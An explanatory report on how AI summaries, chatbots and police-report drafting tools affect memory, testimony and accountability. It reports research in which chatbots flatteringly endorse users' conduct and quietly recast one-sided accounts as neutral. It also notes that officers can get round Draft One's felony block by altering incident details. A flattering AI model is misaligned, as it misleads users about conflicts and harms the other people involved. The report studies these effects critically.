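In a third experiment, people received the misleading information before the accident instead of after, and the effect disappeared. If people simply reported whichever sign came to mind more easily, the order should have mattered less. Wiechert and colleagues think misinformation more likely overwrites the original memory or blocks access to it, but they warn that the change of order could itself explain the result.

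So some of the "false memories" in the AI studies were probably polite agreement or guesswork. Chan and colleagues counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale as a false memory, including the weakest. A participant who hadn't looked at the robbers' arms could sensibly lean towards "yes" after the police chatbot mentioned a tattoo.

The difference may not matter in practice. If the director needs an answer today and has no recording, a wrong answer from Nadia will do as much damage whether the summary altered her memory or filled a gap in it.

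### Would the same words from a person be less misleading?

None of the experiments with AI text gave two groups the same wrong report and told one group that an AI wrote it and the other that a person did. Without that comparison, there is no good evidence that AI text is more dangerous than text written by a person. Studies had established the misinformation effect long before chatbots, using wrong information from ordinary questions, photographs and other witnesses.

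Chan and colleagues came fairly close to the right comparison without intending to. Their survey and their scripted chatbot asked the same questions, but only the chatbot presented itself as an AI police officer. People accepted slightly more false details from the chatbot than from the survey (26.8% against 21.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Acceptance was clearly higher only with the GPT-4 chatbot, which commented on people's answers. Human interviewers can do that too, and Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which interviewers' approving comments strengthened false memories. They also describe a study in which a social robot that gave people wrong information before a memory test misled them about as much as a human did.

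According to Loftus and colleagues, deepfakes (convincing fake videos of real people) create false memories, but apparently no more than ordinary false stories or photographs do. Scientists had feared they would create more.

Distrusting AI may not protect people's memories as much as they hope. *Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory* (Shao, 2026) describes three studies in which people learned a short story and then answered an interviewer's questions, some of which contained false information. Participants thought less of interviewers who stated falsehoods outright, but their opinion of the interviewer was not associated with how accurately they remembered the story. The interviewers were people, so this result may not apply to AI. *AI Doesn’t Just Lie — It Can Make You Believe It* (Flam, 2025) reports that the effects in the MIT studies occurred even though participants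 knew they were looking at AI-generated material.

Readers may also forget that a text came from an AI. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, found that people were poor at recalling whether an AI or a person had written something. Nadia might read a summary sceptically because it is labelled as AI-written, and a month later remember what it said about the Saturdays but forget the label.

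Many AI products carry a general warning that their output may contain mistakes. Studies of other kinds of misinformation suggest that warnings help, but not consistently. Loftus and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which warnings given after the misinformation cut its effect by nearly half on average, but did nothing in some studies and eliminated the effect in others. Warnings given beforehand worked at first but stopped working after long delays. The most useful warnings named the specific detail that might be wrong. So a notetaker would probably protect Nadia better by marking the line about Saturdays as unclear in the recording than by putting a general warning at the bottom of every summary.

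### From planted errors to real ones

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the errors, picking believable false details and then asking about exactly those details. Real summaries instead mix errors that nobody will come to remember, such as an officer turning into a frog, with errors that many people could, such as a decision recorded as its opposite because the software missed the end of "can't".

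A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a summary contains 30 details, of which 2% are wrong, and a reader takes on one wrong detail in five. The second figure is a guess, somewhere between the extra false details that Chan and colleagues found with a survey (11 percentage points) and with their pushiest chatbot (26 points). The expected number of false details per reader is then:

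30 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.12

This works out to about one false detail for every eight summaries read. A person who reads one meeting summary a week would pick up about six a year. Most would be trivial, and the person would have forgotten or misremembered plenty of other things anyway.

The models in these experiments are also old. Chan and colleagues used GPT-4, as did Zhou and colleagues, and the misleading summaries and chats came from a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. Better models should make fewer mistakes, which would lower the 2%. But they may not lower the share of mistakes that readers accept, and that share could even rise if the remaining mistakes are the plausible ones.

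Whether people accept a mistake probably also depends on whom it favours. Nadia would notice if the summary gave Owen the credit for limiting the texts to people nearby, because she remembers saying it and is proud of it. If the summary gives her the credit for the texts themselves, she has no reason to check. The line-up results suggest that errors do the most harm when people don't notice them. None of these experiments compared flattering errors with unflattering ones, although it would be easy to do.

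An error in a shared summary can also change what everyone at the meeting remembers. Loftus and colleagues note that witnesses who talk to each other can come to remember the same wrong thing, and a shared summary could have this effect without any conversation. If Nadia, Owen and a colleague all read that the team agreed to include Saturdays, all three may later say they remember it. The director would think she had three independent witnesses, even though their accounts all came from the same misheard word.

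## Does relying on AI records weaken memory or replace judgement?

Even a record with no mistakes can affect memory. If Nadia knows that a notetaker is running, she may not bother to remember what Owen says. This is cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid, such as a note or a device, in place of one's own memory or thinking. People have always done this, and few worry about how familiar aids like shopping lists affect their minds. But an AI notetaker also determines what gets written down, and a chatbot will also tell Nadia whether she behaved well.

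### Pictures nobody looked at again

For *Point-and-Shoot Memories*, Henkel (2013) sent 27 students round an art museum. Each photographed 15 of 30 objects and only looked at the rest. The next day they answered multiple-choice questions about details, such as what a statue of a Chinese warrior was holding. They got 55% right for the objects they had photographed and 64% for the others.

The students had used some of their 30 seconds with each photographed object to line up the shot. So in a second experiment, Henkel gave 46 students 25 seconds to look at every object, plus extra time to take any picture. They still remembered less about objects they had photographed whole than about those they had only looked at (38% correct against 44%). When they had zoomed in on one part of an object, the loss disappeared (46%), and they remembered the rest of the object just as well as that part. So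 taking a photograph doesn't have to harm memory, and choosing what to photograph may help by making people look more carefully.

Later experiments found bigger losses. Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025), in *The cost of saving*, showed students artworks on a computer and then asked them to pick each one out from three similar pictures, a test they would get right 33% of the time by guessing. They chose correctly 76% of the time for works they had only viewed, 63% for works they had photographed with a tablet and 54% for works they had saved as screenshots.

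If photography harms memory mainly by distracting people, screenshots should have done the least damage, because they took only a few key presses. People might instead be counting on seeing the picture later, but Lurie and colleagues cite an experiment in which the loss persisted even when people deleted their photos immediately. Another possibility is that people have learned to treat saving something as a sign that they are finished with it, and stop paying attention without deciding to. (The evidence isn't unanimous, since one earlier study found better memory for photographed events.)

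It's hard to say what this implies for a notetaker. Nobody has to press anything during the meeting, which might keep people's attention on the conversation, but everyone also knows the software is recording all of it.

### Saving one list to learn another

The best-known claim about computers and memory is the "Google effect", from a 2011 paper in *Science* by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner. They reported that people remembered less of the information they expected to be able to look up, and were better at remembering where to find it. They also reported that hard trivia questions made people think of the internet. After such questions, people were slower to name the colour of words like "Google", supposedly because the words caught their attention.

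The colour-naming result has not held up. A large replication project failed to reproduce it, though Sparrow objected that the project had repeated words too often and used outdated computer terms. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, took account of these objections and still did not find the effect. The data from 89 people were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

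Those failures have little bearing on the first claim, which rests on different experiments. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered deleted information better than saved information, but only if a practice round had shown them that saving worked. *Internet use, users, and cognition* also reports better recall of trivia that people believed the computer had erased, whether or not the researchers had told them to remember it. So the effect seems real in some conditions and probably depends on trust in the saving. If Nadia's notetaker had failed twice last month, she would have reason to keep remembering things for herself.

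Forgetting can also be useful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes experiments by Storm and Stone in which students studied a file of ten words for 20 seconds, either saved it or closed it without saving, and then studied a second file. Stone and Storm report in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning* that the 20 students in the first experiment recalled 43% of the words in the second file when they had saved the first, and 33% when they had not.

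In further experiments, the gain vanished when students thought the saved file might not be available later, or when the first list was short. This suggests that saving helps by stopping the old words from interfering with the new ones. *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset of items are saved* extends the finding to people who save only part of a list.

Screenshots don't seem to offer the same benefit. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) reports seven experiments with 892 students that looked for benefits that might make up for the memory loss. Taking screenshots didn't make students better at arithmetic afterwards or at recognising artworks they saw next. It slightly improved recall of a second set of artworks, but only with particular methods and very lenient marking.

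The results may differ because Storm and Stone's students were trying to learn the words and knew they would reread the saved file, whereas most of the students taking screenshots had no reason to expect a test. If so, offloading works best when people do it on purpose and intend to return to what they saved. These experiments show that people remember less of the particular things they saved. None of them followed people for years, so they don't show that heavy use of records weakens memory in general.

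### Notes that write themselves

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, tested AI note-taking. Their 30 participants, all from the University of Michigan, had said they found taking notes difficult. Each participant watched three lectures on language models, each about nine minutes long, and used a different version of a note-taking tool for each lecture. In every version, they could type their own notes and drag in text that the AI supplied.

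After each lecture they took a short test without their notes, then revised their answers with the notes open. These were their average scores:

| Version | What the AI supplied | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Organised notes every minute or two | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| Intermediate | A short summary about every 15 seconds | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| Minimal | A transcript | 11.9 | 13.3 |

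Students did best when the AI gave them short summaries to select and arrange, and worst when it wrote finished notes. Even with the finished notes open, students scored lower than those who had used the short summaries and had no notes in front of them. The researchers had expected finished notes to help at least with looking things up. One participant admitted to "zoning out" with the finished notes, and another couldn't find things in notes that someone else had organised.

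The students nevertheless preferred the automated version, which they found easy to use. Its ratings were clearly better than the transcript's, but not significantly better than the short summaries'.

Students were tested within minutes of short lectures, so the experiment can't show what people would remember in a month. It also had no version without AI. Students could ignore the AI text, and ten of the 30 did so entirely in the automated version, but they still had it. Meetings may also differ from lectures. Nadia has to follow Owen's list well enough to answer him, and she might do that better if she isn't typing. The result is more worrying for a colleague who sits through the call without speaking and plans to read the summary afterwards.

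### When memory is already failing

Without a record, someone with memory loss may remember nothing. Henkel cites studies in which people with amnesia and other severe impairments wore a camera that took pictures automatically through the day. Looking through the pictures later helped them remember. Fabrizio and colleagues describe similar results with short videos, and report that older adults recalled events in more detail when they had reviewed recordings of them. In all these studies people went back to the pictures or videos, unlike Henkel's museum visitors.

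The studies are often tiny. Two early studies of wearable cameras, published in 2007 and 2011, each followed a single patient. They show that a camera can help someone, but not how many people it would help.

AI aids have even less evidence behind them. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that records conversations with consent, picks out tasks, names, appointments and where people put things, and answers spoken questions about them. It is designed to link each answer to the conversation it came from and to say when it has no record. Ten people with memory difficulties tried it in short, staged conversations. Direct questions usually brought up the right information, and short answers were easier to use than long ones. But the researchers were in the room during the trial, and they have not yet measured how often the answers were correct.

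That measurement matters more for these users than for anyone else. If the assistant wrongly tells Nadia that the meeting is on Thursday, she may remember that it's on Tuesday, but a person with severe memory loss may have nothing to compare the answer with. They could still be much better off with an assistant that is right 95% of the time than with none, provided someone checks the answers about medicines.

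### What a perfect recording leaves open

Suppose Nadia told the director that texting past customers was her idea, and Owen is hurt. They watch the recording together and agree on what was said, in what order and when. Owen read out the option of texting past customers, and Nadia started talking before he had finished the list. She never thanked him, and he never objected.

Owen thinks Nadia was brushing him aside, while she says she was excited by the third option and couldn't wait. The video preserves the sound of her voice, but an eager interruption and a dismissive one can sound alike, especially to someone who already feels slighted. The video also doesn't show whether she lied to the director a month later or had forgotten. If she had messaged a friend on the evening of the meeting to say that Owen had found a great idea, that message would at least show she knew then that the idea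 was his.

More records would not settle whether she treated Owen fairly. That depends on how careful people should be before claiming credit from memory, and on how much credit Owen deserves for reading from a chatbot's list. The two of them also have to decide whether to see the episode as one lapse in five good years of working together or as the moment when Owen stops sharing ideas with her. Treating the recording as an answer to those questions would be overreliance even if every word of it were accurate.

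### Asking a chatbot who was right

Nadia might put the question to a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. Some of the models, including GPT-4o, are no longer the newest, so current rates may differ.

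In the main experiment, 800 US adults each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed their behaviour about as often as ordinary commercial models do. The others got one that didn't take their side. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour.

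Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma, found larger effects on both measures. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves, rather than the flattering one making them more certain. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the critical chatbot gave the worse advice. The imagined dilemmas partly avoid this problem because they came from posts that the forum had already judged. The experiments also measured only what people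 said or wrote straight afterwards, and someone who was unwilling to apologise then may have become willing a few days later.

People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it affected their view of the conflict just as much.

### How one side becomes a finding

Nadia types, "Owen is sulking because I told our boss about my text-message scheme. All he did was read out a list. Was I wrong?" She doesn't mention that the text-message idea was on Owen's list, perhaps because she has forgotten. The chatbot has only her account, so it can't correct the omission. It replies that turning a rough list into a workable plan is a substantial contribution, and that Owen may have his own feelings about recognition.

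The reply restates Nadia's case in calmer language. It leaves out the words "sulking" and "all he did", which showed that the account came from one of the two people in the argument. If she forwards the reply to Owen as a neutral opinion, she may well believe it is neutral.

Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) suggests that this is a common way for chatbots to take sides. The chatbots seldom told users outright that they were right. When one user asked about pretending to be unemployed to a girlfriend for two years, the model replied that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their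 point of view, and that the advice had more effect on people who thought its source was objective.

Stored user memory can also make a chatbot more likely to side with the user, as Bensal and colleagues found in simulated conversations. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes MIT and Penn State research, based on 38 people's interactions, which found that chatbots agreed with users more when memory was on.

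Nadia could upload the transcript, which would at least show the chatbot who mentioned texts first, but the chatbot could still lean towards the person asking. Stanford University reports that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical, though not necessarily fairer. It would be more useful to ask the chatbot for the best case Owen could make, and better still to ask Owen directly.

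### Why people approve summaries without checking them

*Automation bias* is the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Blashki (2026), a doctor in Melbourne, gives a personal example in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*. ChatGPT summarised Blashki's year from 909 conversations and picked out three themes. Blashki accepted the summary "without question", as if it were a considered verdict, and was bothered by this afterwards. The summary was accurate, so no harm came of it, but Blashki had agreed before checking.

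Something similar happened in the note-taking experiment, where students edited 40% of the short summaries they put into their notes but only 8% of the points they took from the automated notes. The researchers had checked the AI text against the lectures beforehand, so the students lost no accuracy by leaving it alone. However, they would probably have trusted it just as much if a few of the points had been wrong, because finished notes look as though someone has already edited them.

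Organisations often rely on a person to review what an AI has written, but even a conscientious reviewer can miss errors, partly because wrong words often read smoothly, like "We can do Saturdays". When Jawaid and colleagues added noise to recordings, their speech-recognition software's word error rate rose from 5.7% to as much as 10.6%. The software left out fewer than 0.3% of the words, because it nearly always wrote a wrong word instead of leaving a gap.

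Another reason is that reviewers seldom find mistakes. If 2% of the details in a summary are wrong, a reviewer has to check 50 of them, on average, to find one mistake. After a few weeks of finding nothing, most people will start to skim. Checking properly would also mean replaying the 40-minute meeting, which the summary was meant to avoid.

Reviewers who were at the meeting may also approve an error because it matches their own memory, as Nadia would with "Nadia proposed texting local customers". The review then makes things worse, because a language model's guess now has a participant's approval.

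Links to the source help because they cut a 40-minute check to 20 seconds. Jawaid and colleagues argue that these links are the only available defence against transcription errors. But if a link leads only to the transcript, the reader will find the same wrong word there. The link has to lead to the audio, and the reader needs a reason to click on it.

### When only one side remembers everything

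Records can also change who wins an argument. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that a party who can store, search and combine the whole history of a relationship gains power over one who forgets most of it. For example, a lender might reject a customer's loan application and, when the customer objects, quote from their old chats. The customer once knew what was in those chats, but has no copy and can't quote anything back.

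The lender can choose which passages to bring up, and the customer can't supply the rest. Dorri and Zwick think the imbalance matters even if the company never exploits it, because people who expect a system to remember everything may hold back. They also argue that forgetting helps relationships. Friends get over a quarrel partly because neither can recall exactly what the other said, and people can change more easily when others don't keep reminding them of who they were.

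This argument is theoretical, without data, and it assumes that the AI's memory is much better than the human's. In practice, AI records contain errors and some expire, but even a flawed record can give its holder an unfair advantage. A lender with the only log could win a dispute even if the log was wrong, because the customer couldn't prove the mistake. Records can also help the less powerful person. A recording can protect a junior employee in a dispute with a manager that might otherwise go to whoever has the higher rank or sounds more certain.

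Dorri and Zwick propose, among other remedies, giving both sides access to the records. The customer could then check the quotations, read what came before them and look for promises that the lender has left out. This would remove much of the lender's advantage in that dispute, but the lender can still compare the customer with thousands of others, and has staff and software to search the records. An AI assistant working for the customer could narrow that gap.

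Another remedy is to build in forgetting, for example by having records expire. This works only if deleted records stay deleted. CJR reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in 2025 that chatbots sometimes brought back memories users had deleted.

Shared access and expiry both put the two sides on equal terms, but they conflict because shared access keeps the records and expiry deletes them. If Nadia and Owen can both search every meeting they have had, neither has an advantage, but either can dig up an old remark whenever they are angry. Keeping only the half-minute about the texts would make old quarrels easier to leave behind, but it would also delete Owen's warning that Nadia's last discount scheme had lost money, which they may need when they plan the next one.

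## Should officers and witnesses give their account before seeing an AI record?

Nadia and Owen can decide what to keep and who reads it first. When police use AI to write reports, departments and software companies make those choices, and the results can help send someone to prison.

Suppose a shop in the US reports a theft, and Officer Grant stops a man named Mark nearby. "The shop says you took a phone off the counter and walked out," says Grant. "Yeah," says Mark. He may be confessing, or he may just be showing that he is listening. A shop assistant, Elena, watches from the doorway. A few minutes later, software can give Grant a draft report that reads "Mark admitted taking the phone." Grant could read it before or after he writes down what he remembers.

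### How Draft One writes a report

The best-known program of this kind is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. When Grant stops recording, the system uploads the audio from his body camera and transcribes it. He can ask for a draft five minutes later.
2. He selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the level of the charge, whether he made an arrest, and how long the draft should be.
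3. The program analyses the transcript and suggests details he could add. He can type or dictate them, or skip this step.
4. A language model writes the draft, normally in the first person. Where the audio lacked something the report needs, it leaves a blank marked "INSERT".
5. Grant corrects the draft and deals with the blanks. He can't submit the report while any remain.
6. He types his name under a statement that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". (Departments can change the wording.)

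The program works from speech and doesn't process the video, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out in a July 2025 investigation. If Mark shook his head as he said "Yeah", the draft will leave out the headshake unless Grant adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see during the call. In Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), Mike Collier, assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, credits this habit with making reports more accurate.

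Describing things aloud also preserves some of what the officer perceived before seeing any record. But an officer can choose words for the microphone, just as Nadia could for the notetaker. If Grant says "OK, so you're admitting it," the transcript will contain his interpretation as well as Mark's answer.

Departments can turn on two safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a reference to a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Neither shows that anyone checked the facts, because moving words around counts as a change and someone skimming the report could notice the absurd sentences but overlook the word "admitted".

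When a department creates a new type of user account, Axon's default settings let those users read transcripts, and so use Draft One, but not play the recordings. Unless an administrator changes this, they can check the draft only against the transcript, which may contain the same mistake.

### What the system keeps

In 2025, the first draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. EFF quotes an Axon product manager who said that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Afterwards, nobody could tell which words came from the AI and which from the officer. This has partly changed:

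| | July 2025, according to EFF | May 2026, according to Axon |
|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | Not stored | Stored if the department turns this on; off by default |
| Later edited versions | Not stored | Not stored |
| List of who used Draft One | No simple way to produce one | Available as a usage report |
| Log of each use | Shows the request and the signature | Also shows the incident details entered and whether the officer added notes |

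In response to new legislation, Axon scheduled a December 2025 release for an option to keep Draft One's first drafts, available only to US police. The Park Record's statement that Draft One doesn't keep original drafts is therefore no longer true in general, but it still holds for any department that leaves the setting off.

A department that keeps drafts can also choose to delete each one along with the recordings it was based on. This saves storage and may protect privacy, but the department then loses both the draft and the best evidence for checking it.

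The newer logs do record one kind of evasion. By default, Draft One doesn't write reports about felonies or arrests. If an officer is blocked and then changes the incident details to get a draft, the log shows both attempts.

Axon (2025) also describes using a language model to compare drafts with the reports officers submit, and storing its assessments. The assessments could show Axon how much officers edit, but a defence lawyer would need both the draft and the submitted report, because the AI's account of the changes could contain errors.

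### Memory first or record first?

The argument for taking people's accounts before they see an AI record comes mainly from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In the ACLU's *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, Stanley (2024) argues that a recording and an officer's memory are two separate pieces of evidence. If the report only reworks the recording, the court has one piece of evidence and a summary of it. The summary may also change what the officer remembers.

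Stanley adds that officers perceive things a camera can't record, such as whether someone seems frightened or hostile. A recording can also include things the officer missed. Suppose the microphone picks up a remark behind Grant that would have justified searching Mark, but Grant didn't hear it. If the draft mentions the remark, the report may give Grant a reason for the search that he didn't have at the time. And a dishonest officer who watches the footage first can find out what the camera missed and make up a story that fits the footage.

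The case for seeing the record first is that people forget things and make mistakes. Grant may have the order of events wrong, or forget that Mark asked for a lawyer. A recording could correct both errors before they do harm.

Research on memory gives both sides some support. In Batashvili and colleagues' first experiment, people recognised more pictures after a reminder, so hearing the recording might help Grant recall things he noticed but wouldn't have thought to write down. But a wrong draft could distort his memory, as wrong AI police reports distorted participants' memories in Spearing and colleagues' experiment. Those participants had only read about an incident, so Grant may be harder to mislead. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* calls for testing of this and other risks.

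If researchers compare the two orders by scoring officers' reports against the video, officers who have just watched it should do better because they can copy from it. That would show that watching helps officers describe the video, but not whether it also distorts their own memories. To test for distortion, researchers could stage an incident in which the camera catches something the officer can't see or hear, and count how many officers later report having perceived it.

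Grant should first dictate a short account of what he saw, heard and thought, and the system should save it. He should then look at the recording and the draft, and write a report that marks what he has added or corrected. This order preserves his independent memory, which nobody can reliably recover once he has read the draft, and still gives him the benefits of the recording.

Police may object that a defence lawyer could present innocent differences between an honest officer's two accounts as lies. John Dean was wrong about many details in his testimony although he was right about the cover-up, and jurors may not be as understanding as Neisser was. But if Grant reads the draft first, the same mistakes may remain, with nothing to reveal them. Courts can deal with honest differences by explaining to jurors that memories and recordings often differ.

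Draft One already has most of what it would need to take an officer's account first. If the department allows it, an officer can generate a report from dictated or typed notes, without a recording. But the system doesn't store the notes, and Axon tells officers to think of them as "an informal memo for your eyes only". When the officer selects a recording, the program shows its suggestions before the officer has added anything. A suggestion such as "Describe how the suspect admitted the theft" (an invented example) would work like the leading questions in Chan and colleagues' experiment. Axon could fix both problems by asking for the officer's account first and saving it.

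Stanley proposes a simpler tool, in which officers dictate their account and software transcribes and tidies it, with the audio kept with the text. This might still save time, since most people talk faster than they write.

The same order makes sense for Elena, who saw Mark's face from a different angle. Police should take her statement before they play her the footage or tell her what the report says. Otherwise, if she says she heard Mark admit it, she may just be repeating the report.

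### Will officers catch the mistakes?

Axon requires officers to review every draft for errors. The Federation of American Scientists describes a Carnegie Mellon University test of this kind of review, in which experienced officers corrected prewritten reports containing false statements, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of these, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife when police encountered him. The officers had no training in editing AI text and no real case was at stake, so trained officers might do better at work.

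The Carnegie Mellon researchers also found that AI programs made errors of this sort. In one assault case, the input gave no reason why the victim hadn't gone to a medical facility, but the program wrote that the victim had refused to go. That sounds plausible, so a reviewer could easily leave it in, and it might make a jury think the injuries were minor.

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, has refused for the time being to accept any police narrative written with AI, according to a memo quoted by EFF. The memo mentions an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who hadn't been at the scene, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even if such a mistake doesn't matter to the case, defence lawyers can raise it whenever the officer who certified the report as accurate testifies. Kym Worthy, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan,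 has warned police chiefs that AI errors can jeopardise cases and is working on a policy, Daily Press reports.

EFF and the ACLU both think police shouldn't use AI to write reports at all. EFF's main concern is accountability. If a report contains a lie and nobody kept the first draft, the officer can blame the software. Stanley also cites Andrew Ferguson, a law professor and expert on police technology, who argues that having to explain a search or an arrest in writing, in their own words, disciplines officers by reminding them of the limits on their power. If Grant had to write out why he thought Mark had confessed, he might realise he wasn't sure. Ferguson's argument applies even when the AI's draft has no errors.

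Police who use the tool are more positive about it, with some reservations. Collier thinks it makes his officers better at their jobs. Ron Wiles, director of the Michigan Association of Chiefs of Police, told Daily Press that AI makes errors and that officers still have to take the time to vet each report.

The City of Boulder, Colorado, asked experts, including prosecutors and senior police, to score narratives written with and without Draft One. Both kinds scored the same for comprehensiveness, neutrality and objectivity, but the Draft One narratives scored better on terminology and used fewer incriminating words, such as "assaulted" and "fled". That could help defendants like Mark, since calmer wording may make a report fairer. But the experts' five criteria didn't include accuracy, and a false confession can be clear, complete and neutrally worded.

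The Federation of American Scientists takes a middle position. It wants the US Department of Justice to fund independent tests of these products and research on training officers to edit AI text. One idea is to plant realistic errors in drafts and monitor whether officers correct them, which would be more informative than planting absurd ones. Under its proposal, departments would start with low-risk reports, such as traffic incidents, and decide whether officers must write down their own observations before seeing any AI text.

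### Does it save time?

Axon claims that Draft One can halve the time officers spend writing reports. According to Daily Press, a 2024 University of South Carolina study found that it made no difference. Stanley describes what appears to be the same study as a randomised controlled trial in a single police department. Anchorage's police tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it because, according to the headline of Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025), it did not save time.

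A 2025 follow-up from the University of South Carolina was more favourable, with patrol officers and supervisors reporting that the tool saved time and improved quality. The tool may have improved, or officers may have learned to use it better. But these impressions are weaker evidence than a trial. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial also believed that AI had saved them time, but their recorded times showed that it had slowed them down.

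The time AI drafts save probably varies between departments. The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey in which 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports, so those officers could save a lot of time. But an officer who mostly writes short reports about minor incidents may gain little, since checking a short draft can take as long as writing the report.

If officers had to write a full report before seeing the draft, there would be little reason to have the software. They could instead dictate what they remember for a minute or two, which would use up little of any time the software saves.

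### What the law requires

US courts have long had rules for witnesses who forget. Under one of them, *refreshing recollection*, a witness can look at a document, put it aside, and testify from the revived memory. Almost anything can be used to refresh a witness's memory, because the evidence is the testimony, not the document. Federal Rule of Evidence 612 lets the other side inspect a document that a witness uses on the stand and ask questions about it. If the witness read the document before testifying instead, the judge decides whether fairness requires giving the other side the same rights.

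The rule assumes that people can tell a revived memory from something they have just read. If Grant reads "Mark admitted taking the phone" a year later, he may sincerely think he remembers a confession. Cross-examination can expose a liar, but it works less well on someone who believes a false memory.

If reading the document doesn't bring the memory back, the lawyer may be able to have it read to the jury as a *recorded recollection*. The main conditions in federal Rule 803(5) are that the witness once knew about the matter, made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in their memory, and can show that the record accurately reflects what they knew. Grant adopts an AI draft by signing it the same day, but it is harder to show that the draft reflects what he knew, because a language model wrote it from a transcript before he had given his own account.

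Neither rule has changed this year, but in April the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered an amendment to a related one, Rule 801, effective December 1. The amendment concerns earlier statements that contradict a witness's testimony. Previously, a federal jury could usually treat such a statement as evidence of what happened only if the witness had made it under oath at a formal proceeding. Otherwise, the jury could use it only to doubt the witness. Under the amended rule, the jury can use it as evidence of what happened as long as the witness testifies and the other side can ask about it. The amendment applies to cases begun after it takes effect, and to pending cases where that is fair and practicable.

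One reason for the old limit was that informal statements might be hard to prove. According to U.S. Courts, the committee behind the change saw no reason to think they were harder to prove than other unrecorded facts. An officer's dictated first account would be easy to prove if the system saved it. State courts, which hear most criminal cases, have their own versions of all these rules.

Two states have passed laws specifically about AI-written police reports, according to the Federation of American Scientists:

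| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Report must disclose the use of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Officer must certify having reviewed it | Yes | Yes |
| Department must keep the first AI draft | Not among the listed requirements | Yes |
| Department must keep an audit trail | Not among the listed requirements | Yes |

This report takes California's certification requirement from EFF's description of the bill, S.B. 524, written before the governor signed it. EFF said then that Draft One, as it stood, would violate the new law. California departments that use Draft One must now turn on the setting that keeps first drafts. As these groups describe them, neither law requires officers to give their own account first.

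Proposed federal Rule 707 would set standards for AI evidence, but it probably wouldn't help Mark. The rule would apply when a party presents AI output without an expert witness and the same content from a person would count as expert testimony. A facial recognition match could qualify. Grant's report would normally fall outside the rule because it describes what he says happened and he signs it as his own.

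The rule is also not close to taking effect. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised it after mixed public comments but chose to consult experts in the autumn rather than publish the new version. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above it also decided in June not to act. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* was written for a symposium, scheduled for October, on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

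The draft note that accompanies the rule suggests that judges look at which records an AI system keeps, which it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. This idea is useful for police reports.

### Did Mark confess?

Suppose Grant dictated this before opening the draft: "I told him what the shop was saying. He kept saying 'yeah', but I wasn't sure he was taking it in." The AI draft reads "Mark admitted taking the phone." Grant's signed report reads "Mark readily admitted taking the phone." At trial, Mark denies having confessed. His lawyer could check three things:

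| Evidence | What it could show | What the lawyer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Grant's exact words, and how Mark said "Yeah" | The means to show that Mark never said "I took it" |
| First AI draft | The AI wrote "admitted" and Grant added "readily" | The means to tell whose words these are |
| Grant's first account | Grant had doubts before he read the draft | The best evidence of what Grant thought at the time |

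With all three, the lawyer can trace the confession from an ambiguous word to a confident statement. This wouldn't prove Mark is innocent, because he might have meant "Yeah, I took it," and the recording might make that fairly clear. If Grant's first account had been "He admitted it straight away," it would have helped the prosecution, because Grant would have said so before any software suggested it.

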